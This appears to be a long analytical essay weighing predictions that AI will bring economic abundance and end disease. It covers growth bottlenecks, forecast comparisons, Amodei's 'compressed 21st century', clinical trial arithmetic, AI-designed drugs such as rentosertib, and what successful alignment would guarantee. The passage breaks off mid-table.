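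| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 95% | 20× | 400× | 3.6× | 72× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 7.2× | 720× |

If 95 per cent of tasks were automated and everyone worked on the rest, twenty times as many people would be available to nurse, teach and repair things. Care could then become plentiful even if robots could never provide it.

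The largest numbers in the table are still unrealistic. Productivity is never unlimited, and if AI added only nine times the effort people now put into each task, output could rise at most tenfold. Workers also need time to retrain, for example from programming to nursing. The right value of σ is also uncertain. Published estimates of how well machinery substitutes for labour mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.9, but they describe past economies, and nobody has measured how tasks would combine in an economy run largely by AI.

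### Whether the last weak links can disappear

These calculations all hold the unautomated share fixed, and believers in abundance reply that it will shrink to nothing. Restrepo argues for this by first defining work as a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an enormous rise in its value. Producing energy and growing food are his likely examples. If machines did only some of the bottleneck work, their output would keep growing while people's output stayed the same, so the human part would become more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using computing power for that part too, however inefficiently. People might keep what Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as crafts, literature and hospitality, but a shortage of it wouldn't stop growth. Once machines did all the bottleneck work, output would grow as fast as computing power.

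The proof depends on AI being able to do every job at some finite cost. If a law reserves a job for people, or if patients flatly refuse a machine, the price of that work keeps rising. Restrepo describes where the economy ends up but doesn't estimate when it will get there.

Jones and Tonetti don't dispute that full automation would have this effect. In their model, if people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves improve. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. The two paths look almost identical for decades because most of the gain comes at the end. With σ = 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent. Both sides should therefore expect a slow start.

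For the same reason, Bayesian Investor holds that the debate about σ matters less than when general-purpose robots arrive. It argues that once human labour is no longer a weak link, growth will run into other limits, such as energy.

### Energy, land and materials

Those limits are real but fairly distant. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Tenfold output with no gain in efficiency would need about 1 per cent of that sunlight and 15 per cent of that land, which would still be a heavy burden on the natural world.

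Pessimists have also been wrong about materials before. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper ten years later, and won. Kovner (2026) recalls the bet in *Is AI Taking Over?* when asking whether AI could create so much abundance that scarcity becomes irrelevant. One decade of metal prices proves little, and Simon would have lost the same bet in many other decades of the century. But the bet illustrates how a shortage raises prices and gives people a reason to find substitutes, which advanced AI could help them do.

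Speed is a more serious problem than quantity. Explosive growth would require the world to add about 30 per cent a year to its factories, power stations and grids. China's economy managed about 10 per cent a year for long periods and about 15 per cent in its best years, so this would be twice the best rate on record. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help close the gap. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list energy supply, grid quality, cooling and the limits of chip-making as possible constraints on growth. They argue that enough investment could overcome some of these constraints, but their model assumes that none of them slows growth. The economist Tyler Cowen, who is optimistic about AI, warns that as AI improves, every other weakness, including regulation and human stupidity, becomes a greater constraint.

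### How quickly organisations change

Inventing a machine is also much faster than getting people to use it well. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff around the new motors. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate its own research, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects.

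A Federal Reserve paper similarly concludes, according to Gizmodo, that generative AI will probably raise productivity, but slowly, because firms need time, money and supporting technology such as better interfaces and robots. Large firms have adopted AI far more than small ones. The paper compares AI with advances in computing, which built up for decades before productivity boomed.

A good reply to the electricity comparison is that advanced AI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign the factory around itself by planning the new layout, writing the manuals and training the staff. New firms could start with AI workers and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Governments have also struggled to hold back profitable technology. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery in the early Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans and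 Parliament repealed them in the 1840s.

This reply works better for software firms than for hospitals, courts and planning offices. Patients can't switch to an AI hospital that their government refuses to license, and judges have no competitors. If the law requires a human signature on one step in twenty, that step is a weak link of the kind in the formula, however capable the AI is.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to the predicted dates, but it doesn't refute the prediction of abundance itself. If organisations took forty years to absorb advanced AI and output still rose tenfold, growth would average 5.9 per cent a year. That is three times the American historical rate, but abundance would arrive about thirty years later than predictions of "abundance soon" imply.

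### From output to prices

Abundance also requires that the extra output make the things people need cheap. If machines do all the work of growing, making and delivering something, its cost falls towards the cost of the computing, energy, land and materials used, and competition brings the price down too. The *Economist* article quoted by Outside the Beltway suggests that manufactured goods could become almost free and food prices could collapse, while childcare and restaurant meals could become more expensive as long as people provide them.

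How much a household gains depends on what it buys. If 40 per cent of its spending goes on things AI makes free, and the rest on rent, childcare and other things whose prices stay the same, its money goes 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as far. This is the complementarity formula applied to a shopping basket, and it means that post-scarcity requires nearly every necessity to become cheap.

Housing is a hard case, because part of what buyers pay for is location, a positional good. Competition may also fail to lower prices, since a company that holds a patent or controls the only suitable AI can keep its price well above its cost, as drug companies do today. Cheap goods help only people who have some income, and once machines do most of the work, people's income will depend on who owns the machines. The claim that higher output will lower prices is therefore well supported for food and factory goods,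 plausible for medicine and care, and doubtful for homes in popular places.

### The predictions side by side

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known low estimate of how much AI will raise productivity. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people by the saving on each. With about 5 per cent of tasks and savings of roughly 15 per cent, productivity rises by less than 1 per cent over a decade. The method is sound for small changes, but the 5 per cent figure rests partly on research from 2023, when AI was far weaker. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with less than 0.1 in his estimate.

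Wynne and Derr, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, chart several paths for American income per person to 2050. One line shoots upwards to show a world where machines can produce everything and scarcity is "solved", and another drops to zero to show extinction. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complains that neither line is based on a model and notes that the rising one is labelled "Singularity: Benign". The criticism is fair if anyone reads the lines as forecasts, but Wynne and Derr call them hypothetical and see little evidence for them. They think it more reasonable that AI will add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would leave Americans a few thousand dollars a year richer in 2050.

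Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy that automates all work within twenty years (summarised in Cunningham, 2025). Growiec and Prettner expect economic growth after full automation to approach the rate at which computing power increases. The research organisation RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. RAND describes the result as an upper bound because it assumes that developers have made the AI safe and aligned.

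| Source | What it supposes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI is worth using for about 5% of tasks | World output 1–2% higher in total after a decade |
| Wynne and Derr | AI is a useful but ordinary technology | 0.3 points of extra growth a year for a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Automation continues as in the past | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| RAND | AI can replace workers completely | 3.8 points of extra growth a year on average (median 2.6) |
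| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as fast as computers have | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation within 20 years | Growth of about 18% a year |
| Growiec and Prettner | Full automation, with no shortage of energy or hardware | Growth approaching 20–30% a year |
| Bayesian Investor | General-purpose robots by about 2030 | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

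Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from the assumptions in the middle column. People who assume that AI will do a few tasks predict a small gain, while those who assume it will do everything predict explosive growth. Because the forecasts rest on different assumptions, they can't simply be averaged. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth.

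Economists writing in 2026 mostly expect a slow start. Conversable Economist (2026), discussing Jones's work, concludes that the effects on total growth will probably look modest for years, perhaps for a couple of decades. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey reported by Money and Banking, several hundred experts most often ranked AI's eventual importance with that of electricity and the car, and gave it about a one-in-three chance of matching the printing press. Erdil and Besiroglu, who take explosive growth more seriously than most, put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100 at about even.

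### What the latest figures show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate reported by Axios in November. That is fast for a rich country, but at that pace output would take about 55 years to rise tenfold. Part of the growth came from companies spending on data centres and other AI equipment, which counts as output when it happens, even if the equipment never makes anyone more productive.

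Productivity is the better sign of whether AI is replacing labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to its average since the Second World War. The statistics miss some free services, but including them is unlikely to raise growth much. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

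So an explosion in growth has not begun, but the figures don't rule out a later one, because the weak-links theory predicts a long period without one even if every task is eventually automated. The faster schedules can be tested soon. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth in income per person passes 6 per cent a year by 2030. If it is still close to 2 per cent then, abundance by 2040 will be much less plausible.

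## The argument that AI will end disease

The fullest argument for the end of disease is in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology.
2. Making them takes skill more than money or equipment.
3. AI could do everything a biologist does, so it could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.
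4. Experiments cause delays that no amount of intelligence can remove, but many experiments can run at once.
5. Drugs that work very well get through trials quickly, in about a year.

Dario Amodei concludes that the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress could fit into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into a single year, because too many experiments would have to succeed on the first try.

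### What Amodei expects

| Condition | Result within 5 to 10 years | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant strains that evolve in hospitals |
| Cancer | New cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing cures most people who already have it | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
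| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage already done |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions tied to the brain's structure, such as psychopathy |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity and others | Much better treatment | He names nothing |
| Ageing | A lifespan of about 150 years | Proof, which could take longer than the decade |

Amodei writes that this list is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He estimated what human scientists would achieve in a century without AI, then assumed that AI would achieve the same in a decade. The list therefore depends on two guesses, and he could be right about how much AI speeds up research but still overestimate what scientists would achieve in a century.

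Amodei notes, for example, that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, which he says puts us on track to eliminate most cancer this century without AI. At that pace the death rate would fall by 87 per cent in a hundred years, and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150. Much of the progress so far came from people smoking less, a gain that each country can make only once. New cases have not fallen nearly as fast as deaths.

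Amodei does not think that intelligence can do everything. He lists five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, even a vastly more powerful computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
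- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an aligned AI would not simply override them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. His critics mostly accept his list of limits but disagree with him about how quickly AI could get around them, which determines whether the work takes ten years or fifty.

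### Does progress depend on a few brilliant discoveries?

Most of Amodei's examples of major discoveries are tools, including the gene-editing method CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, better microscopes, the mRNA technology behind the main COVID vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Few biologists would deny that such tools matter enormously, but the rate of one major discovery a year and the claim that these discoveries drive more than half of progress are Amodei's own estimates.

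If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and AI makes only that half ten times as fast, overall progress becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is still within Amodei's range, but five years would bring only about 27. Amodei answers that everything else mostly follows from the big discoveries. It often follows slowly, though. Researchers first got mRNA to work in living mice in 1990, thirty years before the COVID vaccines. They first engineered immune cells along the lines of CAR-T in the late 1980s, and American regulators approved the first such treatment in 2017.

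Amodei points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and he takes this as evidence that skill is what's scarce. But success also brings grants, equipment and the best students, so repeated success could reflect resources as well as talent. He adds that many important projects were small and unfashionable, which may be true, but nobody keeps count of the similar projects that led nowhere.

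His best evidence is that scientists could have made some discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. This example supports him less than it seems to. In 1987, researchers found a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They learned that it was part of an immune system only after matching the sequences between the repeats to viral DNA in 2005, which required databases of sequenced viral genomes. Even a genius in 1990 would have had few viral sequences to compare. Once the data existed, the gene editor followed within about seven years.

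Amodei also mentions that the scientific community long neglected mRNA vaccines. The person who championed them had the right idea but lacked money and open-minded colleagues. A million AI biologists might have good ideas and run into the same problem, unless their owners could pay for the laboratory work themselves.

### Can AI do a biologist's whole job?

Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but can't produce any. Amodei replies that he means a different kind of AI, a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents new ways of measuring things, and directs laboratory robots or human staff much as a professor directs graduate students.

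AI agents did not yet work like this in early 2026, even by Anthropic's account. When the company announced partnerships with two research institutes that February, Fortune (2026) reported that Jonah Cool of Anthropic saw the agents' role as taking over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the discoveries.

Derek Lowe, a drug chemist who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, is probably the best-known sceptic in the drug industry. In BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), he called himself "a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist" about AI. He thought AI was least able to solve the problems that the industry most wanted solved. The hardest of these are choosing a target (the molecule in the body that a drug should act on) and predicting whether a drug will poison people. AI has improved a great deal since Lowe spoke in May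 2024, but most of the difficulty still lies in these two problems, because both depend on facts about the human body that nobody has yet measured.

The most ambitious test of a virtual biologist so far came on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said a similar analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

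Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, found the work "genuinely intriguing".

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared key results with Claude, which it had used for years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. NDTV's *Did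 AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

If Claude found the pattern independently, the episode is good evidence for part of Amodei's argument, since the agents put in almost 20,000 hours of work in less than a day. It is weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries beyond human reach, because a human team had found the pattern first. Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much its scientists guided the agents. The search covered only the work done on a computer, and it will take experiments to find out what the enzymes do and whether anyone can turn them into a tool.

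### Why AI has advanced faster in mathematics

In 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results show what AI can do when intelligence is the bottleneck. Everything needed for a proof follows from known rules, and a program can check each step without a laboratory, a patient or a regulator.

Quick checking also makes AI easier to train, since a system can try something, find out whether it worked and adjust. In one year, a system can learn from almost 9,000 attempts in a row if each check takes an hour, but from only 52 if each attempt is a week-long laboratory experiment. If it has to wait for the result of a six-year trial, it learns nothing for six years. Running many experiments in parallel produces more data, but it doesn't help when the design of one experiment depends on the result of the last.

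The successes in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that AI can do the reasoning Amodei's argument requires. But they are little help in predicting how fast biology will advance, because biologists still have to test even a brilliant hypothesis.

Some biological problems resemble mathematics. Amodei's favourite example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold succeeded in a few years where decades of physical modelling had failed. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out one at a time over half a century, and few other problems in biology have such a large, clean set of known answers.

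### Slow experiments and poor data

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the publisher Asimov Press, responded to Amodei from a laboratory perspective in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024). McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks that many of the obstacles in biology are physical rather than computational.

A routine step such as copying a piece of DNA and putting it into a cell takes up to a week. Biologists often work with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, but human cells divide about once a day. Cost also limits how many ideas researchers can test. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it stopped falling around 2020. Someone who designs a large protein on a computer still has to spend hundreds of dollars on DNA to find out whether it works.

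Biologists also understand much less about cells than outsiders tend to assume. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes that code for proteins, and hundreds of its genes have no known function. If a researcher moves a plant gene into *E. coli*, nobody can predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. When scientists deleted an important gene, *Akt1*, in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died soon after birth, while the rest seemed entirely normal.

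One solution would be a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build one. McCarty argues that they can't do it by computation alone, because the model would need measurements of how cells change from moment to moment, and most current methods give only a snapshot. He compares this to the chicken-and-egg problem, because AI would help people invent better instruments, but the best AI models of cells would need those instruments first.

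Robots would help less than one might expect. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. His laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques expects people to stay closely involved until a robot can notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

Anthropic has run into a more mundane version of the same difficulty. In a 2026 post on agents in biology, the company described how inconsistent labels in public databases can lead agents to miss relevant records or mistake a partial genome for a complete one. This is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since it requires only better-organised data.

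A good reply to McCarty is that people already make discoveries with today's poor data and slow tools. A reader at Asimov Press, answering a different critic of Amodei, pointed out that an AI as capable as the best researchers would by definition need no more data than they do. It might also think of faster ways to get data, such as growing miniature organs to test drugs on. Most of the discoveries on Amodei's list are tools of this kind, so he can accept nearly everything McCarty says about today's labs. But the new tools would have to come early in the decade to speed up work in the rest of it, and people or machines would have to build each one with today's slow methods.

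### How fast could clinical trials go?

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests whether it is safe, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II checks for signs that it works in patients, and Phase III is meant to confirm this in a larger group. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter trials fail.

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A typical new cancer drug lengthens life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. Drugs that work very well should get through trials faster. He points to the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

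He repeated the point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, saying that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". He also worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could assess them, so that the approval process "will get jammed up". He wants regulators to drop some requirements designed for drugs of doubtful benefit.

Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replied that this argument confuses a trial's chance of success, which better drugs would raise, with its speed, which depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators, shipping supplies and waiting for the disease to run its course. Teslo, a geneticist by training who co-founded a project to make trials faster, thinks better drugs will do little to speed them up. She credits Amodei with the idea that trials will take one year. In the podcast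 transcript, Patel supposes this, but Amodei's 2024 essay gives the same figure.

Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs unusually well in rats, so 83.7 per cent of the Phase III trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Even with this much confidence in a drug, the trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs are still in late-stage development.

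Teslo's example shows that a high chance of success doesn't shorten a trial. But Amodei's argument is about something else, namely how large a drug's effect is. Suppose a trial gives half its patients a new drug and counts fractures in both groups. Write *r* for the risk of a fracture with the drug, divided by the risk without it. By a standard formula, a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit needs about

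42 / (ln *r*)²

fractures in total. A drug that prevents 30 per cent of fractures has an *r* of 0.7, and its trial has to wait for about 330 of them. A drug that prevents half needs about 88, and one that prevents 90 per cent needs only about 8. So a spectacular drug could prove itself with a small fraction of the patients and waiting time that today's drugs require, and on this point Amodei is right.

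Safety testing is harder to speed up. To be reasonably sure that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case, however well the drug works. If the harm takes five years to appear, they also have to follow those patients for that long.

The COVID vaccines were also a special case. The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine enrolled more than 43,000 people in under four months. Because the pandemic was spreading among them, 170 fell ill within weeks, which was enough to measure how well the vaccine worked. Governments had paid for doses in advance, and companies overlapped steps that they normally take one after another. Doing this for hundreds of drugs at once would be much harder. A trial of a pill to prevent Alzheimer's would also have to last until some of the participants who didn't take it developed the disease.

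Researchers can avoid some of the wait with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density can stand in for fractures, but Teslo reports that qualifying it for use in trials took 12 years of work, mostly because different companies held the data and nobody had much reason to pay for pooling it. Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart patients drugs that reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

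The length of trials also affects which diseases companies work on. American regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money. If AI multiplies good drug candidates and trials stay as they are, cures for diseases whose trials give quick results could arrive well before treatments for ageing, which might take decades to prove.

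Amodei and Teslo agree that the rules should change. Teslo recommends Australia's approach to early trials, in which an ethics committee reviews the plan and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. AI could help draft such reforms, but legislators and regulators would still have to adopt them.

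### The bottleneck arithmetic

How much AI can speed up drug development depends heavily on trials. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of laboratory work and six of trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast and trials don't change, development still takes 6.4 years.

| Laboratory work | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | none |
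| 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6× |
| Instant | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7× |
| 4 years | 1 year | 5 years | 2× |
| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 7.1× |

Shortening trials to one year would speed up drug development more than making laboratory work instant, even if AI gave no help in the laboratory. Doing both would bring the speed-up close to Amodei's tenfold. For cancer drugs, the gain from faster laboratory work alone would be even smaller, because their trials take 10.8 years on average, according to an estimate quoted in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

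AI could also work on many more drugs at once, so progress doesn't depend only on how long each drug takes. If AI started ten times as many projects every year and trials took six years, only projects from the first 3.6 years would finish within a decade, bringing 36 ordinary years' worth of new drugs. If trials took one year, projects from the first 8.6 years would finish, bringing 86 years' worth. Only the second figure falls within Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years.

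Ten times as many projects would normally need ten times as many patients and trial sites. But if drugs were better and half of them succeeded in trials, compared with a tenth now, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments.

Some diseases will also need several attempts, each informed by how the last one did in patients. Amodei allows for "a few tries". Three attempts in a row would take 4.2 years with one-year trials and more than 19 with six-year trials. For diseases like Alzheimer's, whose causes are still unclear, this delay may be the most serious objection to his dates, though not to the claim that AI could eventually cure them.

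### How drugs discovered with AI have done in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues published the most widely cited count of such drugs in 2024. They reviewed the projects of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

| Phase | Succeeded | Rate | Usual rate |
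|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | about 87% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | about 40% |

A likely explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which is most of what Phase I tests. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and AI had made no visible difference there. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives this explanation, which fits Lowe's view that choosing targets is one of the hardest problems.

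The numbers are too small to settle much. With 4 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 74 per cent. The Phase I rate may also be high because many of the companies worked on well-understood targets, where unexpected problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that much of the data came from the companies themselves.

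If the Phase I advantage is real and nothing else changes, it would raise a drug's chance of passing all three phases from about 12 per cent, the product of the usual success rates, to about 20 per cent. That would be a substantial gain for drug companies, but much less than a tenfold one.

Reviews from 2026 still rely on this count, which stops at the end of 2023. Several prominent AI drugs had setbacks in 2023 and 2024. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, and Exscientia dropped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Science Friday's *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* (2025) reported that no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by October 2025.

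The drug that has gone furthest is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This deadly disease scars the lungs and has no known cause. Existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company went from target to a molecule ready for safety testing in about 18 months. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the usual time at four to five years.

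After safety tests in healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks and let them stay on their usual medicines, as described in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. With only about 18 people in each group, a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. Side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

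The first patient in the Phase III trial received the drug on 9 September 2026. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial is meant to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines. Each patient will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors will know which. Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator, expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

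Rentosertib's timetable illustrates how clinical trials limit the overall gain from faster laboratory work. The drug entered its first human trial in 2021, so approval in late 2029 or 2030 would come eight or nine years later. AI saved about three years in the laboratory, which makes the whole process roughly 1.3 times as fast. Amodei could fairly reply that Insilico's software was far from a virtual biologist and that a drug with a much larger effect would need less testing.

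The Phase III trial will also bear on Lowe's doubts. Xu says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before the AI identified it as a target. If the drug works when tested in 320 patients over a year, AI will have found a new target that matters in people, though one success would not show that it can do so reliably.

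## Whether a good future follows if alignment succeeds

AI that can make goods cheap and cure diseases will do so only if someone directs it to or it pursues those goals on its own. Many people who expect superintelligence think this depends mainly on alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a common view that either developers fail to align AI and the result is a permanent catastrophe, or they succeed and other problems mostly get solved as a result. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view. Whether the view is right depends first on what the AI is aligned with.

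### Three meanings of success

| The AI is aligned with | What success guarantees | What a good future still requires |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's instructions | The AI does what its operator asks | Operators who ask for good things, and limits on those who don't |
| One group's values | The AI promotes what the group cares about | A group that cares about everyone else |
| What humanity would want on ideal reflection | The AI aims at what people would choose if they knew more and thought longer | Very little, if people would choose plenty and health |

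Companies mostly train their systems to follow instructions while refusing some harmful requests, and they have commercial reasons to do so. A company can easily find out whether people liked a poem or whether a program ran, and customers pay for both, but nobody knows how to score an answer for making society more just. So AI that obeys its operators, within limits that its developer sets, will probably come well before AI that pursues the good of humanity. An obedient system would be perfectly aligned whether it helped a customer design a vaccine or market cigarettes.

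If AI is aligned with one group's values, the result depends on which group it is. A government might align AI with the welfare of its own citizens, who could then have abundance and good health while the rest of the world had neither. That would not be post-scarcity, which has to include everyone.

The most demanding definition of alignment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In 2004 he proposed building AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on it. Under this definition, it is nearly true by definition that a good future follows if alignment succeeds. But alignment also becomes much harder to achieve, and nobody has a concrete method for it.

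People can switch between meanings of "alignment" without noticing. Suppose someone gives companies a 60 per cent chance of building obedient AI, and thinks AI aligned with humanity's ideal wishes would have a 95 per cent chance of bringing utopia. Multiplying the two gives 57 per cent, but the result is meaningless because the figures refer to different kinds of alignment.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that humanity has one stable set of wishes for even an ideally aligned AI to follow. People's values conflict and change, and AI that millions of people use could itself change them. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose choosing the AI's principles through a fair process instead of looking for one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but points out that people would then have to agree on which processes are fair.

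Good aims can still lead to harm without good information. Großmann imagines AI that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless until a new germ appears that relies on a very similar bond. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to obey them.

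Defining any AI that leads to a bad result as misaligned would close all these gaps, but "alignment succeeded" would then mean only "things went well", and nobody could test for it in advance. Großmann gives the example of an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000. Everyone involved might reasonably have called that AI aligned, but if transformers later did severe harm, this definition would make it misaligned.

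### Soares's near-certainty

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is close to certain of the conditional claim in its ideal form. The institute wants companies to stop developing AI until someone has solved alignment, so he is no optimist about where AI is heading. In 2022 he sorted the possible futures of the reachable universe into seven categories:

| Category | How good it is |
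|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value |
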